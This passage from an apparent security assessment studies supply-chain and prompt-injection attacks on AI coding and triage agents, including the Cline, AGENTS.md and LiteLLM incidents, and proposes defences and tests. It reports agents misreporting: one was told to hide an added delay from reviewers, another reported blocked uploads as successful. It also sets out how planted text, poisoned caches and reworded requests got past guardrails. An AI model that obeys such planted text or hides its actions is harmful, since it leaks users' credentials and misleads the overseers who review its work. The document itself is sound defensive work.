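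Cline's lock file didn't prevent the attack. The release job used a hash of the lock file to name each cache entry, which kept the job from restoring packages meant for a different dependency list. But files stored under the right name aren't necessarily genuine, and anyone could calculate the name from Cline's public code.

The tokens for Cline's nightly job also worked for publishing the production version. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for its nightly and production versions. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but somebody with a nightly token could upload one without that approval.

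### What is known about the attacker

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, the AI agent platform. The only other change to the package was the version number. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, people had downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's count, reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

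OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the same method could have installed a program that steals credentials.

It is less clear how the attacker got the token:

| Step | What adnanthekhan showed | What is known about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A bug report makes the agent run commands | It worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository | Nobody has confirmed that the attacker did this |
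| Malicious files enter the cache | The technique had worked on other projects, but the researcher didn't try it on Cline's own repository | Odd failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February suggest that somebody did this |
| The release job leaks its tokens | The job restored the cache and had access to the tokens | Somebody had a working npm token by 17 February, but the method of theft is unconfirmed |
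| An unauthorised release appears | Not tested | Confirmed by Cline |

The bug-sorting agent is the most obvious route, but adnanthekhan says it is unclear whether the late-January intruder used it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent.

### Why the token still worked

The researcher reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. After these and three more attempts to reach the company failed, the researcher published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The suspicious failures in the nightly jobs started 30 days after the first report, so a prompt response might have prevented the theft.

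When Cline's staff replaced the npm token, they deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which listed no active tokens but didn't include the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed the researcher adnanthekhan and claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. The researcher told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. Six days after that reply, somebody used one of the old tokens to publish version 2.3.0.

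Trying the old token would have revealed the mistake. Cline now checks the credential itself whenever it replaces one, instead of relying on a management page. It has also switched to short-lived publishing identities for npm and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

### The same weakness in other products

Cline could have known about the danger before it added its agent. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported on 4 December that the security company Aikido had found this pattern, which it named PromptPwnd, at at least five Fortune 500 companies. Jobs built with Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub's AI Inference could be vulnerable, depending on their settings.

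Claude Code and Codex normally run in a pipeline only for people who can change the repository. Both have a setting that lets anyone start the agent, and Cline had turned it on. Codex is vulnerable only if a second unsafe setting is also used. Daelman, who works for Aikido, confirmed exploits for only some of the jobs with this pattern, and Aikido sells a scanner for it.

An agent can leak secrets even when its commands are restricted. Google's agent could run only a few commands, but one of them edited bug reports. In a private copy with test credentials, Daelman got the agent to write its model key and GitHub token into a report, where any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the job within four days.

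In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks that place instructions in titles and comments on GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, and exposed API keys and access tokens. According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, GitHub had protected its agent with a firewall, a scan for secrets and a filter on the agent's environment variables, but the attack got past all three. A network firewall doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent posts the secret on a site it is supposed to use.

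All three companies paid Guan's team a reward, but Claw Times reports that none published a security advisory or assigned the flaw a CVE number, the usual public identifier. Customers who rely on vulnerability databases to learn what to update would have missed it.

Read-only access can also be dangerous if the agent can publish what it reads. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agent on GitHub that could read an organisation's private repositories and comment on its public ones. In July 2026 Levi reported getting it to copy a private file into a public comment using only a plausible request in a bug report. GitHub's guardrails were meant to stop this, but a small change in wording got past them.

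OpenAI's agent for labelling Codex bug reports most closely resembles the parcel company's agent. Worty and Madder (2026) describe in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* how they escaped the agent's sandbox, poisoned a cache and gained control of the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm. They disclosed this in November, with OpenAI's permission, nine months after the details of Cline's flaw became public.

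### Instruction files that coding agents pick up

Coding agents on developers' own machines also read text that somebody else may have written. Many follow a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers explain how to work on a project. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*). Agents are supposed to obey these files, so an attacker who can plant one doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data.

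Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious npm package, but Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation.

Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox by default let a website save a file there without a click, though they show a notification. An attack would also require the user to start an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it. About half of Forever's customers run agents there, but these customers are companies, so this doesn't mean that half of all developers do.

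Forever tested the attacker's original file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts replaced the real package with a harmless one that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

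The file got Codex to register a new MCP server in its settings. The command that was supposed to start this server installed the malicious package instead. Codex uses the same settings in every folder, so it would have run the command in each later session, even after the user deleted the file from Downloads. To end the attacker's access, somebody also has to remove the server from the settings.

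For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file with a different attack. In it, they presented a server they controlled as the company's internal gateway and asked the agent to send its model requests there, along with the user's login token. This worked about 50% of the time. The two success rates can't be compared directly because the attacks were different, but the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

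Both attacks needed the agent to change its own settings, and a vendor could make those settings impossible to change without human involvement. Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are following instruction files as designed, but this understates the vendors' responsibility.

Packages can plant instruction files too. Researchers at NVIDIA built a package that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and to leave the delay out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised package, whose code can already do harm. But a change that reviewers miss could remain in the program after developers remove the package.

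Asking an agent whether a package is safe carries a similar risk. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an attack in which text spread across a library's files gets the reviewing agent to run the attacker's code. The parcel company should therefore isolate any agent that reviews outside code. Its developers should start agents only in project folders and should review changes to instruction files as they do changes to code. The security team should get an alert when a new MCP server appears in an agent's settings.

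### A safer bug-sorting agent

An earlier suggestion for the parcel company was to give the bug-sorting agent a token that permits only labeling. The Cline case shows that this isn't enough if the agent shares a cache with the release job, because the agent can then reach the build pipeline without changing any code. The restricted token then removes only the code repository from the ten nodes the agent can reach, leaving nine.

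A safer design splits the work into two jobs. The *sorting job* runs the model but can't change anything:

- **Input:** Ordinary code passes the model one bug report and a list of teams. The model can't open links, private code or other reports.
- **Tools:** The model has none, since it doesn't need to run commands to choose a label.
- **Secrets:** The job has no repository token, and the model key stays in the AI gateway. To use the gateway, the job gets a token that expires within minutes and has a spending limit.
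- **Network:** The job can connect only to the gateway.
- **Cache:** The job runs in a separate repository, because jobs in the same GitHub repository can share a cache. The release job doesn't restore cached files from anywhere.

The *labelling job* can write labels but has no model. It checks the result against fixed lists and accepts only one of four urgency levels and one of six teams. The job gets the report's number from GitHub, not from the model, so an attacker's report can't change the label on someone else's report. If the result contains anything unexpected, the job leaves the report for an employee to sort.

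The fixed format limits what an attacker can get out of the sorting job, but it doesn't make secrets safe there. Each report has 4 × 6 = 24 possible results, so 28 reports have 24^28 possible combinations, slightly more than the 2^128 possible values of a typical encryption key. If the job had access to such a key, an attacker who controlled the model could encode it in the labels of 28 reports.

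Strangers can still get their own reports mislabeled. An "urgent" label should therefore do no more than notify an employee, and staff should regularly read a random sample of the reports marked as minor.

### What the company gives up

The parcel company mainly needs to know how urgent a report is and who should handle it, and the safer agent can still decide both. The agent can't read the code to find the cause of a bug, try to reproduce it, look for duplicates or write to the person who reported it. Cline would have lost more with this design, because it wanted its agent to respond to people as well as sort their reports. Cline removed the agent on the day the flaw became public, and later said any future automation would be read-only and unable to run commands.

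The parcel company can recover some of these features. Ordinary code can search for reports with similar titles and show them to an employee. The model could also return a third value that selects one of a few prewritten replies, such as a request for the version number. Releases will take longer without a cache, but adnanthekhan expects a difference of only a few minutes.

For harder bugs, an employee could read the report and then start a more capable agent. The employee should check the raw text, because the attackers in September hid their commands in HTML comments, which web pages don't display. The agent should still run without secrets or a shared cache, since it may read other text from strangers while it works. A person should approve anything before the agent posts or sends it, as Cyber Security News' *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* recommends.

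### Testing the design

Since a failed attempt to trick the agent proves little, the assessor should assume that an attacker already controls the model. In a copy of the pipeline, the assessor can replace the model with a test program and check what it can do:

| The test program tries to | Pass |
|---|---|
| List every credential in the sorting job | It finds only the short-lived gateway token |
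| Contact a test website and post a comment on GitHub | Both attempts fail |
| Save a marked file in the cache | The release job never restores the file |
| Return an unknown team, extra text or another report's number | The labelling job changes nothing and alerts an employee |
| Send thousands of requests to the gateway | The gateway stops it at the spending limit |

The company may also want to measure how often the real model follows a stranger's instructions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source framework for this. It creates temporary GitHub repositories and runs real jobs in them instead of simulating the agent's tools. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, as with the tests of poisoned tools.

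## Tracing a compromise from one component to its users

In October 2026 an attacker got into LiteLLM through a tool for running AI agents. A leaked key opened the tool, so the attacker didn't have to trick a model. Eleven days later, LiteLLM's pipeline published a version of its AI gateway that stole users' credentials.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own report, is the fullest source. It replaced updates that LiteLLM had posted during the investigation, some of which were wrong. An earlier theory, repeated in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), was that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway. Outside evidence in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) supports part of the final account. It dates the first theft of secrets from LiteLLM's repository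 to 10 October, the day LiteLLM gives for the break-in. Much of the account of what happened inside LiteLLM's other systems relies on the company's own statements.

### The chain as a graph

Each row of this table is an arrow in a reach graph like the parcel company's.

| From | To | Permission used | Cheapest change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code repository | Agent platform | A master key that still worked | Revoke the key |
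| Agent platform | Owner's GitHub account | The owner's token, stored on the platform | Give the platform its own account with few permissions |
| Owner's GitHub account | Two engineers' accounts, internal systems | Adding build jobs that could read secrets | Keep engineers' tokens out of build jobs |
| Owner's GitHub account | Release repository | Switching off the repository's rules | Put the repository under a separate owner |
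| Release repository and two stolen accounts | PyPI, Docker registries | Starting and approving a release | Require an approval that the owner's account can't remove |
| PyPI, Docker registries | Users' machines | Running code in the newest version | Pin the package or image by hash |

The changes in the first two rows are the most valuable because they keep the attacker away from the owner's account. Anyone controlling that account could change the rules for every repository and so undo many of the later protections. For example, even without the engineers' tokens, the attacker could have used the owner's token to change who was allowed to approve a release.

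### From a leaked key to the owner's account

On 27 May a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key for the company's agent platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

Overwriting a commit leaves its key exposed, because other people may already have copied the key and GitHub can still show the old commit to anyone who knows its hash. The key remained valid for another 136 days, until the attacker used it on 10 October. Revoking it would have been the easiest fix in the chain. As in the Cline case, trying the old credential would have shown that it still worked.

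The platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and the one it used belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited what the token could do. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but this check doesn't apply to tokens from its command-line program. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every LiteLLM repository.

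A separate account that could only propose changes to a few repositories would have been enough for the agents. An attacker who took over that account could still have proposed malicious code, but somebody else would have had to accept it.

### From the owner's account to a release

The attacker used the owner's token to add jobs to internal repositories. These jobs sent out any secrets the pipeline made available to them, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers and credentials for several internal systems.

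After the March compromise, LiteLLM introduced isolated environments. These protect much better against a malicious tool inside one job than against somebody who can write new jobs and choose which secrets those jobs request. GitHub can create a temporary token for each job, so LiteLLM probably had little reason to keep engineers' own tokens there.

Next, the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change, even though the attacker now had several people's tokens. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off and made the change directly.

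As a further safeguard, LiteLLM normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

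Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the device requirement with the owner's token anyway, and probably used the other tokens to attract less attention in the logs. Relaxing the requirement still made the attack easier, because otherwise the attacker would have had to switch off a second safeguard, giving LiteLLM another chance to notice. That might not have helped much, since nobody stopped the release after the attacker switched off the first safeguard.

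### How long the malicious version was available

The release went out at about 4:40 a.m. in California. Wang and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* give these times for 21 October, apart from the last, which comes from research by the cloud security company Wiz:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM notices |
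| 13:23 | PyPI freezes the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen cloud credentials |

The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Four Docker tags pointed to the malicious version: "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so even a company that had chosen "main-stable" as the cautious option was exposed. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not exposed.

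Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to Martin, who says the attack hit tens of thousands of users. As in March, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. The count can even miss some victims, because a company may download a package once and copy it to many machines, and the figure doesn't seem to include the Docker images.

Most installations probably avoided the malicious version, 1.107.0. It averaged about 470 downloads a minute over its 104 minutes on PyPI. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that LiteLLM usually gets 97 million downloads a month, or about 2,200 a minute. The comparison is rough because downloads vary through the day.

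By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. This is weak evidence that there were none, since companies may have missed a theft or kept quiet about it. The attacker began trying Amazon cloud logins stolen by the malware about four and a half hours after the upload. A company that learned of the attack when LiteLLM did would have had about three hours to replace its cloud credentials before then.

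### What the malicious version did

The release contained a credential stealer and a *back door*, which lets an attacker return and run more code. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran whenever Python started on the machine, as did the malicious code in March's version 1.82.8.

According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the malware searched for:

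- login keys for other machines, and credentials for cloud services and build pipelines
- passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI development tools
- environment variables
- model providers' keys in the LiteLLM gateway's own database

On a cloud machine, it also requested temporary credentials from the metadata service, so it could steal cloud access even if nobody had saved a cloud password there.

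### Why an AI gateway reaches so far

Companies install a gateway so that each application doesn't need its own key for every model provider. This makes keys easier to replace and spending easier to track, but it puts all the keys in one place. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM server gets every provider key it holds, along with the secrets that decrypt its stored credentials. Encryption protects the keys if an attacker steals only a copy of the database, but it does little against someone who controls the running gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt each key to use it.

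The gateway also handles the text of every conversation. For the parcel company, this includes the customer's question, the tool descriptions and whatever the MCP servers return. The input filter can't protect any of this from the gateway, because the application sends the text there after the filter has approved it.

An attacker who controls the gateway can change the text passing through it as well as read it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* used a compromised gateway to insert tool calls into the replies that an agent received. The agent, Claude Code in one example, normally gets its model's tool calls through the gateway and has no way to distinguish them from inserted ones. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, and a model that refuses every malicious instruction gives no protection, because the gateway can replace its answer.

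Gateways can also hold cloud permissions and connect to internal systems through MCP, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Wiz set up decoy systems to observe attackers, who exploited LiteLLM, mined cryptocurrency and tried to steal credentials from running AI systems.

### What thieves do with model access

Running a large model is expensive, so access to one is worth stealing even if the thief has no interest in the victim's data. In *LLMjacking*, criminals run AI services through someone else's account, and the owner gets the bill. The attacker who tested the stolen Amazon logins checked which AI models each account could use, which Wiz said matched this pattern. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker had also looked mainly for keys to model providers. This is fairly good evidence of the motive, though the same malware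 could have served other purposes.

A gateway's spending limits apply only to requests that pass through it, so they don't stop a thief who has the provider's key and can contact the provider directly. If the thief used $200 worth of model access an hour for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the parcel company would owe $12,000. A $5,000 limit set with the provider would reduce the loss, but the thief would use it up in 25 hours, and the support assistant would then stop working.

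The provider will attribute the thief's requests to the parcel company and could also suspend the company's account if the requests break the provider's rules. But a key that only permits requests to a model doesn't give access to the customer database, so LLMjacking by itself is usually much less serious for customers than a gateway takeover.

### Flaws in the gateway's own code

A company can also lose control of its gateway without installing a malicious release. On 13 October, eight days before version 1.107.0 appeared, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM's gateway.

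One flaw, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. LiteLLM lets administrators manage the gateway and gives other users limited or read-only access. Woollacott explains that any user, even one with read-only access, could reach functions meant for administrators. That user could read files on the server, replace the administrators' credentials and make the gateway download and run code.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-59823, allowed server-side request forgery. An attacker could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to their own server. The gateway attaches a provider's key to these requests, so the attacker would also receive the key.

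Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that the flaws affect versions before 1.83.9 and that an attacker needs an account on the gateway. LiteLLM had announced in April that version 1.83.0 fixed CVE-2026-35029, and stressed that outsiders without a valid key couldn't exploit it. Requiring a key gives some protection, but less in a company that gives one to every developer, because an attacker would only have to steal one of them.

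*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or had no login. The scan couldn't reach gateways on private networks, which may be more or less secure. Wiz also found that one of LiteLLM's MCP addresses accepted any token, and that a feature for writing custom guardrails let a signed-in attacker run code with full control of the machine.

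Nothing in LiteLLM's report suggests that the October attacker used any of these flaws. Companies that installed the newest version on 21 October received the malware, while those still running a version from early spring avoided it, but the flaws meant that any user might take over their gateway.

An assessor can check for both of Check Point's flaws in a copy of the gateway that holds fake keys. A read-only account should be unable to use any administrative function, and an ordinary user should be unable to make the gateway send a request or a key to a test server that isn't on the list of approved providers.

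### The same compromise at the parcel company

Suppose the parcel company uses LiteLLM as its gateway and restarts it at noon UTC on 21 October, using the Docker image tagged "latest". The gateway runs on its own machine. The customer-database server returns only the signed-in customer's records, as recommended earlier.

| What the attacker wants | When the attacker gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
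| Keys for the model providers | At once | The gateway's database holds them |
| Cloud credentials of the gateway's machine | At once | The malware requests them from the metadata service |
| Free use of the models | After a second step | The attacker has to use the stolen keys |
| New conversations | After a second step | The attacker has to use the back door to read the gateway's traffic |
| Records of customers who are chatting | After a second step | The attacker has to insert a tool call |
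| Support tickets | After a second step | The attacker has to insert a tool call |
| Records of all other customers | Out of reach | The database server checks who has signed in |
| The database password | Out of reach | Only the database server and the backup program need it |
| The company's code and releases | Out of reach | The gateway's machine holds no credentials for them |

The malware takes the keys and cloud credentials automatically, within minutes. The later steps need more work from the attacker, who may have thousands of stolen accounts to choose from. LiteLLM removes the image from Docker at 14:20, but the parcel company's downloaded copy keeps running. If the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day, evenly spread, and the company replaces the gateway at 18:00 UTC, about 250,000 requests will have passed through the malicious version.

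To get a customer's record, the attacker waits until the customer asks a question and then adds a tool call to the model's reply. The assistant sends the call to the customer-database server, which receives what looks like an ordinary request from a signed-in customer and returns her name, address and orders. The assistant then sends this result to the model through the gateway, so the attacker gets a copy. The output classifier doesn't catch the theft because it checks only the answer shown to the customer. If the company reaches its guardrail models through the same gateway, the attacker may also be able to forge their verdicts.

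The tickets are more exposed than the customer records, since the ticket server can read and change every ticket. An attacker could copy old tickets from customers who aren't chatting, including any addresses they contain. The attacker could also put instructions for the assistant in new tickets, and these would remain after the company replaced the gateway and all its keys.

The last three rows of the table depend on details that the company should check. If the gateway's cloud credentials can read the company's password store, the attacker can use them to get the database password. With that password, the attacker can read every customer's record if the database accepts connections from the gateway's machine. The attacker could also read old conversations if the gateway keeps them in its own database, but not if it sends them to the separate log store and has permission only to add entries.

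The damage would also depend on where the malicious package was installed. A developer might install LiteLLM's Python package in a build job to test the assistant. If every job holds the credential for the live servers, the malware could steal it and give the attacker the build pipeline's full reach of eight nodes, including the whole customer database. If only the last job holds that credential, a test job would expose the company's code and test credentials but no customer records. On a developer's laptop, the malware would find whatever the developer had saved, such as browser passwords and cloud logins. The parcel company's inventory should therefore include every machine that installs the gateway's package, as well as the machine that runs the gateway.

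## Limiting the damage and recovering

The attacker who controlled the parcel company's gateway could take the model providers' keys within minutes but couldn't get the database password, because the gateway's machine had no access to it. Controls like this one keep working after an attacker has taken over a component. They also shorten recovery, since staff have fewer credentials to replace and machines to rebuild.

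### Controls that still work after a compromise

An attacker can move between components through stolen credentials, executed code, text that a model follows, or false verdicts, and no single control blocks all four.

If each component has its own credential, with only the permissions it needs, a thief who copies the ticket server's token can't use it on the customer database. Staff can also revoke the token without interrupting other components. The stolen token still gives access to every ticket, because the ticket server needs that access. ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which limits how long a stolen copy works, although an attacker who still controls the server can request a new one.

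Running each component in its own container or virtual machine limits what malicious code can reach. For MCP servers, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) lists these settings: read-only access to files outside named folders, a list of approved network addresses, limits on processor time, memory and disk space, and no credentials inherited from the host machine. A malicious package in one server then can't read another component's keys. But the server still has to send text to the assistant, so isolation doesn't stop instructions planted in that text. An isolated input filter can still return false verdicts.

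Restricting outgoing connections makes it harder for malicious code to send out stolen credentials or download more code, but it doesn't prevent misuse of an approved destination. A ticket server, for example, has to connect to the ticket system, so an attacker could make the server write stolen data into a ticket and then use their own account to read it.

Human approval for irreversible actions, such as refunds, protects against planted text and false verdicts. The payment system has to enforce it, because an attacker with the payment credential can bypass an approval step in the assistant. ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval does little to prevent data theft, since employees can't review every lookup and nobody can take back a leaked address.

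Logs that a component can't alter help staff find out which of the four routes the attacker used, though they don't block any of them. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A component should therefore be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. It can still add false entries, so the company also needs records from other systems, such as the ticket system and the outgoing proxy.

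### What the NSA and allied governments recommend

The NSA's May 2026 recommendations cover MCP, while the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers AI agents in general. An assessor can turn several of the recommendations into tests:

| Recommendation | Source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Send outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods | NSA | A connection to an unlisted test site fails |
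| Deny each server any files and internal networks it doesn't need | NSA | A test program under the server's account can't open them |
| Give messages an expiry time and protection against reuse | NSA | The server refuses a copy of an earlier message |
| Log each call's exact inputs and the identities involved | NSA | The assessor can find a marked test call in the log |
| Give agents no write access to logs | ASD's ACSC | The agent's account can't change or delete an entry |
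| Check permissions again for each request | ASD's ACSC | A call fails if staff removed the permission a moment earlier |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them | ASD's ACSC | A test request waits for an employee |

MCP has no built-in message signatures, so the company would have to add support for signatures and expiry times to both the client and the server. Logs of exact inputs can contain customers' addresses or even passwords, so the company should remove secrets from the logs and restrict who can read them.

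Other recommendations are only principles. The NSA advises organisations to define boundaries between components they trust to different degrees and to filter tools' outputs for planted instructions, but it doesn't say how many attacks a filter should catch. ASD's ACSC recommends lowering an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour but doesn't explain how to calculate it. Neither document sets a deadline for revoking credentials or a retention period for logs, so the company has to choose its own limits.

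ASD's ACSC also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out the parcel company's assistant, which handles home addresses. Restricting the assistant to the signed-in customer's records reduces the risk but doesn't make the data less sensitive.

### How well containment works

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured how much isolation reduces an agent's usefulness. They gave a coding agent 18 tasks with planted instructions and 12 harmless ones, and ran each task twice under five kinds of protection. They counted an attack as harmful if a secret reached a test server, the agent contacted an unauthorised server, or a protected file changed.

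| Protection | Harmful attack runs, out of 36 | Harmless runs completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Rules for each tool call | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 | 12 |
| Rules and sandbox, with a mediator | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox stopped every harmful effect but also broke all 12 harmless runs that needed a network. The mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent, restored those uploads. But it checked only the destination, so it also delivered secrets to the approved server. A search for complete lines from the secret file missed the last two leaks because they left out the label in front of the secret.

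In a smaller follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa permitted only one fixed public message. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break differently. A more tolerant version blocked the attacks and let the legitimate uploads through. This approach works only if the company knows in advance what a component needs to send. Under the strict version, the agent reported each refused upload as successful, so staff should check the receiving system instead of asking the agent.

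The experiments used one small model, and only a third of the attack runs caused harm without protection. The result of zero is therefore encouraging, but it is based on few attacks.

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) tested a gateway that checks every call against the caller's permissions. It blocked all 18 scripted attacks and let all 25 legitimate tasks finish. With simpler controls and an operator who approved every request, 11 attacks succeeded. When the operator refused every request, 3 attacks still succeeded and only 14 legitimate tasks finished. Liu wrote the attacks to break the same rules that the gateway enforces, so the perfect score mainly shows that the checks work as designed.

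Live models are a harder test. Without the permission checks, a DeepSeek model carried out four of the attackers' goals, including a money transfer. With the checks in the gateway or in Liu's own system, it made malicious calls in five sessions, and the checks blocked them all. A GPT model never attempted an attack, but under the gateway's strict permissions it completed 16 of 24 ordinary tasks instead of 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Like Singh and Srinivasa, Liu found that once a caller had read sensitive text, the checks let it send that text to any approved destination.

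Singh and Srinivasa quote results for two other research systems on AgentDojo, a common test of attacks on agents. Progent, which checks tool calls against fixed rules, cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. CaMeL, which prevents untrusted data from changing the agent's plan, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Narrow rules can therefore reduce task completion much less than cutting off the network does.

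In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) put MCP servers in containers and gave each one a list of permitted files, addresses and other resources. This stopped all nine attacks that needed a resource outside the list and added about 0.6 milliseconds per operation. It couldn't stop a poisoned description that redirected another server's payments, because that attack used only permitted resources.

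The evidence for *MCP gateways*, which connect an application to many MCP servers, is more mixed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that show the model every tool with three that make it look up tools as needed. With GPT-5.4, planted instructions succeeded in 47.2% of tests when the model saw every tool and 30.9% when it had to look them up. The model completed 87.2% of ordinary tasks without lookup and 85.1% with it. The older GPT-5.1, however, completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks with lookup, compared with 75.3% without it.

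Nearly all of the security gain came from exposing the model to fewer poisoned tools. Lookup made no clear difference when the malicious text was in the data a tool returned, so it wouldn't protect the parcel company from a malicious ticket. Zheng and colleagues ran each test once and didn't test an agent without a gateway, so the results don't show whether adding a gateway makes an application safer.

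They also used the products' default settings, so a buyer who wants to rely on an optional security feature may have only the vendor's claims about it. The NSA warns that security proxies for MCP are still maturing. Claims about pipelines deserve similar caution, since LiteLLM acknowledged that the changes it made to its pipeline after March had not prevented the October attack.

None of these experiments measures the benefit of separate credentials or protected logs. The argument for those controls is based on incidents and on analysis of what an attacker could reach.

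### The order of response

After an attack, a company should stop new releases, isolate the component, preserve evidence, revoke credentials, rebuild, notify people, and watch for reuse. LiteLLM took most of these steps in March 2026. It paused releases, had the malicious packages removed, replaced its maintainers' credentials, and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. It also compared 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images with the source code, and published a new version six days after the attack.

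Suppose the parcel company's outgoing proxy raises an alarm at 10:00 on Tuesday because the ticket server has tried to contact an unknown site. Staff find a malicious package in the server's latest release, which went live at 16:00 on Monday, so an attacker may have controlled the server for 18 hours. The company had pinned the server's own code but not all its dependencies.

1. Stop new releases. An engineer freezes the build pipeline, because the build job installed the same package and another release could spread it. The engineer also turns off any automatic restart that would download a fresh copy.
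2. Isolate the server. The engineer cuts its network connections but leaves it running, because switching it off would erase its memory. The application turns off the ticket tools, and the assistant tells customers that it can't look up earlier tickets.
3. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the server's memory and disk, along with the logs from the proxy, gateway and ticket system. They store the copies where the server's account can't reach them and suspend the automatic deletion of old logs.
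4. Revoke credentials by reach. The ticket token comes first because it opens every ticket from any machine. Next come the credentials of the build job that installed the package, the cloud identity of the server's machine, and any passwords that people have typed into tickets. Staff revoke all of these before issuing replacements.
5. Rebuild from known-good versions. Staff set up a new machine with the last release from before the malicious package and lock all its dependencies. If the attacker could have changed the pipeline, they rebuild that first and don't rely on its signatures.
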